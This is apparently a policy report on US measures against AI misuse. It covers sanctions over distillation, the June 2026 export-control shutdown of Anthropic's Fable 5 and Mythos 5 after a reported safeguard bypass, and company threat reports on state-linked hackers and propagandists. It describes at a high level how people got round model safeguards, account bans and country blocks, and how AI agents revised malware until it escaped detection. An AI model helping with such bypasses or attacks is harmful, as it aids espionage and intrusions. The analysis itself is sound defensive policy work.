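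Some critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because American companies trained their models on material taken from the internet, sometimes against its owners' wishes. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue an American company in an American court, while a laboratory in China is largely out of reach. It adds that the government has an interest in keeping capabilities from the Chinese military regardless of how Anthropic behaved.

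### Would sanctions change anyone's behaviour?

The argument for sanctions is that they could deter violations of providers' terms. IAPS notes that the laboratories presumably knew they were breaking the terms, and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of what they obtained. An Entity List entry could cut off their access to chips, and blocking sanctions could cut off cloud services, dollar payments and foreign partners. For companies that Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve, the law adds little beyond these losses.

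Sceptics point to the long record of weak American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. Listing may also be too slow. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas H.R. 8283 allows 210 days before a vote on listing anyone. A listing also does not put a developer out of business. Zhipu released another model in November 2026, almost two years after it went on the Entity List, though Commerce had listed it over military ties, not to stop it distilling.

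Just Security argues that optional sanctions give a president something to trade. He can offer to withhold them in exchange for an end to the campaigns, which he could not do if they were automatic. This works only if the laboratories expect him to act, and more than four months of apparent silence after Bessent's warning will not have strengthened that expectation.

Retaliation is the most serious risk. American AI companies have little business in China for Beijing to damage, but China can also cut off supplies to foreigners. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing strongly opposed even the October sanctions, which named no leading AI laboratory. Just Security recommends tying each step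 to documented conduct, stating what would reverse it, and preparing contingency plans. Those measures might make a dispute less likely to escalate, but they would not replace the minerals if China withheld them.

Sanctions would also burden American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and some of the largest already offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. If the Treasury blocked those developers, it would be unclear whether an American firm could keep using one of their models it had already downloaded. The Treasury could ease the change with general licences and time to wind down contracts. These burdens are a good reason to try a narrow ban on AI services before a full block, since the narrow ban would not affect American users of Chinese models.

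A narrow ban would also leave more gaps abroad, because US law applies to foreign suppliers only in limited ways and distillation traffic can pass through almost any country. Maldonado therefore wants the US government to act jointly with other countries that have leading AI industries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and France.

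## What happened when the United States barred all foreign nationals from two models?

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was its first use of export controls on an AI model. For the next two weeks, no customer of any nationality could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for and fix flaws in important software.

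Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation no US company had received before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

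A second dispute concerned the Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked, and the firm named in press reports denied any link to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

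Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the order by reporting a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

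Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available. A US official later told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

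### Two legal grounds, both stretched

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. This one applied to nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

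One of the two grounds Lutnick cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for consultation between agencies and public notice (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

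The other ground was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreign nationals.

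Both grounds also require access to count as an export, and Commerce had previously said that access to cloud software does not. The department seems to have treated access to the models as a "deemed export". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a chat with a model releases any technology, since the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code.

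The government could reply that a model's answers are enough, because a rival can distil a model from them. According to the essay, the rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program without its source code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to the code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate dangerous answers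 from harmless ones. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the reported bypass was, which the two sides disputed.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers working from Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority and asked the judge to set it aside. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its own law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no ruling prevents Commerce from using the same two grounds again.

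### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, thought its changes were inadequate and demanded more.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter that removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

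Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model. It could examine a list of partners for Mythos 5, but anyone with a credit card could use Fable 5, and only the safeguards could stop a stranger from using the model's hacking skills.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests. It blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view seems at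 odds with the decision to pull the model.

Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. In a more specific announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards on those models. It also promised prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

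Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it is not a neutral source, but an AI company planning its next release would also want to know what could bring the controls back and how it could challenge them.

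### How dangerous was the bypass?

The administration could begin its case with Anthropic's own warnings that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was therefore fit for the public only if its safeguards held, and one of Anthropic's closest partners reported that they didn't. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

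Officials also saw Fable 5 as the first test of the 2 June executive order, which relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with government testing. In their view, if a company could dismiss a warning days later, the voluntary approach had failed. The Korean episode had already made them doubt Anthropic's judgement about whom to trust. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspected Chinese-linked access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order barring foreign nationals. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

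Anthropic disputes most of the rest. People close to the company say that it never refused to fix anything, that the first call included no details, and that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

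More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, mocked the administration for being willing to sell advanced chips to China while wanting to keep Britain from using American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, had less sympathy for Anthropic. He thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

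Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced is more convincing than the government's. The company named the models it had compared, and many outside specialists took its side. But officials also worried about what the next bypass might produce, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports that concern. It says that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any provider at present, and that someone will likely find a way to unlock a wide range of abilities eventually. A government that takes this seriously might reasonably want the power to recall a model. It is harder to explain why the US government used that power against one company over a minor example and left comparable models on sale.

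### Allies, employees and customers

The order cut off some of the American government's closest partners. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An administration official called the idea of exempting any country "completely illogical", the New York Post reported in *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

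Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, among others, responded that access to frontier models was now critical infrastructure and that they needed more control over it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A paper from the University of Surrey recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The EU's experience supports this advice, because Anthropic had no power to honour its offer to the EU.

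Singapore reacted more calmly. Its digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) told parliament on 7 July that frontier models help with specific uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small share of demand. It said capable models were already available for most purposes. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access for the foreseeable future, and planned to work with several providers to avoid depending on one.

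*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) predicts a more lasting loss of trust. It notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised access without borders, and that Japan's Sakana soon promoted a model as free of export control risk. Z.ai can't have built its model overnight, so the order only gave it a selling point. The two product launches don't show whether many customers switched.

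The order also conflicted with American trade policy. Since July 2025 the administration had been running a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes. A foreign ministry deciding whether to buy a package now had to consider that the US government might suddenly cut off access to part of it.

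The ban threatened to lock out foreign staff at the AI companies themselves. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only after two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban like this one locks out most of their engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens and the export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign.

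Some effects on allies may have outlasted the order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although similar American organisations received it. It isn't clear that the June order was the reason.

### Could anyone have carried out the order as written?

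Anthropic could not have identified every barred user in one evening. It had been checking the identity of some consumers since April, but Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people. A passport would not have settled every case, because an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States was allowed access but one on a work visa was not. Business customers would have been even harder to check because Anthropic's contract is with the company, so Legion would have had to keep its Canadian developers separate from its American ones.

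With several months' notice, a provider could refuse everyone until they proved their status. Americans would then have to hand over documents too, and many would probably go to a competitor that didn't ask for them.

But if Lutnick wanted the models offline, the government may not have needed the nationality rule to work. Export law covers exports and foreigners, and gives Commerce no general power to recall a product from Americans. The immediate ban on all foreigners had the effect of a recall because the company could comply only by taking the models offline. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a carefully prepared nationality rule would perform. The exemption of 26 June was far easier to apply because it named employers and covered their foreign staff, so nobody had to separate employees by nationality.

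### Did the order fit the risk?

Lutnick said he feared that Chinese, Russian or other hostile military intelligence services would use the models. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, so the order mainly added a ban on citizens of other countries, including Legion's Canadian developers. Its terms did not bar American criminals from using the models.

The government has a reasonable argument for not exempting Britain. A Russian agency could open an account through someone in London as easily as through someone in Moscow, and probably more easily. But it could also use someone in Ohio, so the argument supports switching the models off for everyone or admitting only vetted users, rather than barring only foreigners.

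The order also treated two problems as one. The bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and the worry was that the wrong organisation might be on its partner list. Commerce could have dealt with that from the start by approving each partner by name, as it did two weeks later, and American defenders would have kept access to the model in the meantime.

### Did it buy time?

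Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that an administration official said on the first night that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic built the new filter during that time, when nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5. Anthropic's account of the settlement covers the filter and the company's promises to the government, but doesn't mention whether federal systems had become any safer.

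The value of the pause again depends on how severe the bypass was. If weaker models could do the same work, attackers lost very little in those 19 days. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access for at least two weeks, and for longer if they were not on the list of US organisations approved on 26 June. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners. Anthropic might also have been able to train the filter while Fable 5 was still running. The administration says the company would not have acted without pressure, which Anthropic denies.

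The order did give the government leverage. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, but after the order, under threat of a second shutdown, it promised them more access and resources. Other developers could see what had happened. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without the need for a nationality order.

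## How do AI companies find and ban state-linked users, and what have their reports shown?

AI companies also ban individual accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft employ investigators who look for hackers, spies and propagandists misusing AI, and the companies publish some of the results as *threat reports*. These reports are the main public evidence on what banning an identified user achieves.

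OpenAI's reporting began in February 2024, when it and Microsoft disclosed that they had cut off five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and ordinary criminals (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025).

### From a signal to a ban

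Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of the signals that start an investigation: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, partners that share intelligence, and public information. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles for African news sites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, with exposing a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic.

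Investigators then must work out what the user is doing, which is hard because hackers ask for much the same help as office workers. For example, a spy may want a polite email in fluent Japanese, as a sales manager might. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across many requests instead of judging single messages. Investigators also search social media for text the model wrote and compare the users' tools and targets with what security firms have published. In one Chinese case, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send *phishing* emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software.

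The next step is attribution, which means deciding who is behind the activity. The companies' conclusions vary a lot in how firm they are:

| Case | Company | Evidence included | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean-speaking malware developers | OpenAI | Language, working hours, and overlap with a security firm's report on attacks on South Korean embassies | Consistent with North Korea, but no attribution |
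| Fake consultancy with job offers for US officials | OpenAI | Prompts in Simplified Chinese during mainland working hours | Likely in China, no agency named |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Anthropic | Prompts in Chinese, and targets that match the priorities of Chinese state security | Aligned with the Chinese government, with low confidence that the user was a contractor |
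| Covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | A planning file that named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as recipients | High confidence in a link to UAE officials |
| Three Iranian propaganda operations | Anthropic | Users who named their own employers, official branding on documents, and public records | Three named state institutions |

The firmest attributions often depend on users' carelessness. The Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for.

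Once a company identifies an operation, it bans the accounts and, in some of Anthropic's cases, the organisation behind them. Anthropic also adjusts its detection tools to recognise the same behaviour in future. Both companies share technical details such as web addresses with other companies and, in some cases, with governments. This can help Meta, for example, find and remove fake Facebook profiles, which an AI company can't remove itself.

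AI companies don't always ban a user as soon as a model refuses a request. The user tied to Chinese law enforcement still had an account at the end of October 2025, about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first refusal, it would not have learned from that account that the campaign went ahead. A company learns more by watching a hostile user for longer, but the user also has more time to get help from the model.

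### Hackers

The hackers in OpenAI's October 2025 report used ChatGPT for routine tasks. One Chinese-speaking cluster overlapped with groups that security firms had tied to attacks on Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks. Its members asked for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, sought help fixing their software, and researched how to automate more of their work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI disabled the accounts and passed details to other companies, but it could not confirm whether the hackers went on to automate the work, or with which model.

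In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more ambitious campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, which adds that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation.

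Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the method spread anyway. By September 2026 Anthropic was seeing it in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software that does much of the same job had made the method easier to copy.

The most serious espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report concerns Russian hackers. The company says its evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

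When security products learn to recognise a piece of malware, its makers normally have to rewrite it by hand, which used to slow spies down. The Russian group automated this work with AI agents that checked whether its malware had been detected and revised it until it was no longer detected.

The group also broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026, which supports part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it disrupted the group's activity, but not whether the spying stopped. The hackers lost access to Claude, which they could try to replace with another model or with people, but they presumably kept their malware, their servers and whatever they had already stolen.

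It can be hard to tell whether a user is state-linked, as one Chinese case shows. Anthropic traced what it calls a sustained espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations, and one of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown security flaws in one month. They also collected the kind of material state intelligence services want, including American military documents. Yet all the break-ins they worked on by hand were against victims in China, and one of the students was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. They could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or building a portfolio.

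Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini. Its main finding was an attack that Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent, which worked fast but left obvious traces. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking, which doesn't establish that they worked for the Russian state.

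### Propagandists

The companies call covert propaganda campaigns *influence operations* and rate each one's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A Category One operation stays on a single platform and shows no sign of reaching real audiences, while a Category Four operation has reached mainstream media. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed the material.

The Chinese law enforcement user's progress reports described a large programme called "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province alone. By the user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Takaichi did even worse. The most popular video OpenAI found had four views, and the user reported that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its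 first few days. Those removals probably hurt the campaign more than losing ChatGPT did, since the user was using ChatGPT only to edit reports.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a different kind of Chinese operator, probably staff at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. The posts attracted little attention. OpenAI noted the irony of using an American model to attack American AI, and said it could not tell why the operators hadn't used a Chinese one.

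In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a more elaborate Russian operation. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute rejects OpenAI's account, but researchers it listed say it falsely claimed a connection to them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

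The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) states that the company's models did not write the articles on the website, so the ban left most of the operation in place. But the promotional posts led OpenAI to the website. The publicity may have done more damage than the ban, because an institute that depends on looking respectable suffers when its listed experts disown it.

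The operation with the widest reach was a research centre in Latin America that a Russian group secretly ran, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI reported on it in October 2026 and placed it in Category Five, the highest rating it had yet given to an operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group used ChatGPT mostly for office work, mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Much of the centre's published material seems to have been genuine research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

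The Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic also had an audience before he started using Claude. A radio station that the Wagner Group founded in 2017 broadcast his material every day. Claude wrote scripts, staff contracts and criteria for judging employees' articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. It refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. If he had lost the account, he would have lost Claude's help but could still have broadcast on the station.

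### How much did the models help?

The companies' views of how much AI helps hackers have changed a great deal. In February 2024 OpenAI thought its models gave the five groups only limited, incremental help. In October 2025 it still found no evidence that its models had provided new tactics or novel offensive abilities. Eleven months later Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Google gave a similar warning that month about attackers with few resources (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

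Some of this change reflects how people use the models. The hackers in OpenAI's 2025 report asked for pieces of code and used them elsewhere. By 2026 hackers were letting Claude run commands inside their victims' networks for hours at a time. The attacks were still mostly familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords and unpatched software. Anthropic said the change was in the cost of the labour. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

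The companies' commercial interests may also influence these judgements. OpenAI's finding of "no novel capabilities" reassures people about its product. Anthropic sells AI and often warns about its power, so a dramatic finding supports its message. The two companies' very different reports came weeks apart, in October and November 2025. The later shift is easier to believe because Google, which investigates attacks involving other companies' tools, reported it too.

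Anthropic has published statistics on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though these are not specific to state-linked users. About two thirds had used Claude to write malware or otherwise prepare an attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). AESOP Academy (2026) reports that the share of medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% to 56% over the year. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have got better at finding the dangerous ones, since the figures cover only accounts that it caught.

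The companies' view of propaganda has barely changed. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that AI helped propagandists produce more text and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Later evidence supports him. In one Russian case from February 2026, a user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Anthropic likewise found in September 2026 that most of the propaganda it caught drew little or no genuine interest, and that state media had the widest audiences.

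Weapons and warfare may turn out to matter more than hacking or propaganda. Anthropic's September report also included an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces, according to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026).

These findings are little guide to misuse of the strongest models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the period up to August 2026. It credits the models' safeguards, but Fable had been on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

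### Users who come back

Many banned users try again. In 2024 OpenAI banned a Russian marketing operation it called "Stop News", and by October 2025 it had found and banned the operation again. The operators had moved towards short videos by then, using ChatGPT to write scripts and instructions for other companies' video generators.

Others switch accounts often. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation and then abandoned it. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news for an opposition party rotated through 29 Claude accounts. He wasn't state-linked, as far as Anthropic could tell, but a government agency could presumably manage at least as many. Banning one of 29 accounts barely hinders its owner, so a provider has to recognise the person's habits as well as the account.

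Banned users can also move to a competitor. The same actor ran an operation that OpenAI shut down in 2024 and one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on ChatGPT. The tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign that was using Claude to write batches of 50 posts in the voices of ordinary citizens.

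Sharing information between American companies helps less when a banned user switches to a Chinese model. The Chinese law enforcement user wrote that teams in his province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, where no provider can ban them. Many groups also use several models at once, so a ban from one company leaves them with the others. The user exposed by Meta's lead, who was probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

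A ban may still have an effect even if the banned group returns. On its second attempt, "Stop News" drew little engagement. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four retweets. VIGINUM, the French government's agency on foreign digital interference, observed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The exposure apparently changed the group's methods, though the group kept operating.

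### What the reports leave out

The reports describe only the cases that companies found and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Martin points out that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Without a total, outsiders can't tell whether state-linked misuse is growing or what share of it the company catches.

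The published cases probably overrepresent careless users. Several named their employers or pasted internal reports into an American company's chatbot. A careful intelligence officer who asked only for translations and small pieces of code would look like any other customer.

The reports are weakest on outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot track an influence operation's material once it is published outside Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next. OpenAI could not establish whether the fake consultancy's emails to American officials were sent or answered. Readers of a typical report can therefore learn what a user asked for and when the company intervened, but not what the operation would have achieved otherwise.

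Even the ratings of reach can be wrong. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with several British websites. It revised that assessment after VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the websites' knowledge. Outsiders could find this error because the websites were public, but they cannot see the conversations on ChatGPT or Claude.

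The figures on China's "cyber special operations" come from the operators' own reports, which a user was editing, apparently for superiors. People who write such reports have good reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real posts, including rare hashtags, but said it could not prove or disprove all the others.

Technical details make a report easier to check. Martin notes that Anthropic published indicators that security teams can use to search their own networks for the same attackers, and that it analyzed several campaigns in more depth than OpenAI usually does. If a dozen victims find the same traces, the case no longer depends on Anthropic's word. The most useful figures for measuring how well bans work would be how long each account was active before the company closed it and how many of the same people the company later caught again, but the companies don't routinely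 publish either.

### Many of these users were already barred

Many of the users in these reports came from countries that the companies already exclude. The operators in OpenAI's June, August and October 2026 cases used VPNs to get access from China and Russia, and the Iranian propagandists used them to reach Claude. State-linked users can get past location checks, and most don't seem to have found it difficult.

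The reports don't show how well country blocks work, because they cover only the people who got through, not those who gave up. Suppose OpenAI finds ten Russian propagandists on ChatGPT. Its report would look the same whether only ten had tried and the block stopped nobody, or a thousand had tried and the block stopped 99% of them. Country blocks probably stop few professional operators, since a VPN costs a government agency very little, but they may stop many casual users.

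A country block also makes some bans easier to justify. OpenAI could not establish that the Korean-speaking users developing malware were North Korean, and many of their requests looked innocent. If it had shown that they were in North Korea, it could have closed their accounts without proving harm.

The reports also contain many operations from countries that the American companies serve. Anthropic's September cases included an advertising agency in France, a technology company in Istanbul and a campaign linked to UAE officials, who arranged for ghostwritten testimony intended for the UN Human Rights Council. These cases show that some misuse comes from countries that aren't on any list of adversaries. Even with strict enforcement of its country rules, Anthropic would have had to find the UAE campaign by investigating what the user was doing. The cases can't be used to rank countries by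 how much they misuse AI, because the companies may search harder for Chinese and Russian users than for French ones.

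## How well have targeted sanctions worked, compared with embargoes on whole countries?

AI companies began reporting bans on state-linked users only in 2024, and they seldom know what those users did next. For more than thirty years, governments imposing economic sanctions have chosen between cutting off whole countries and targeting particular people and companies, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

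### Why governments turned away from embargoes

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a general trade embargo on Iraq. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) recall in *Economic Sanctions* that economists tended to expect the cost to drive Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait within a year. Many political scientists doubted that economic pressure would make a leader give up something he had gone to war over. The United States and its allies drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the embargo lasted, with changes, until 2003.

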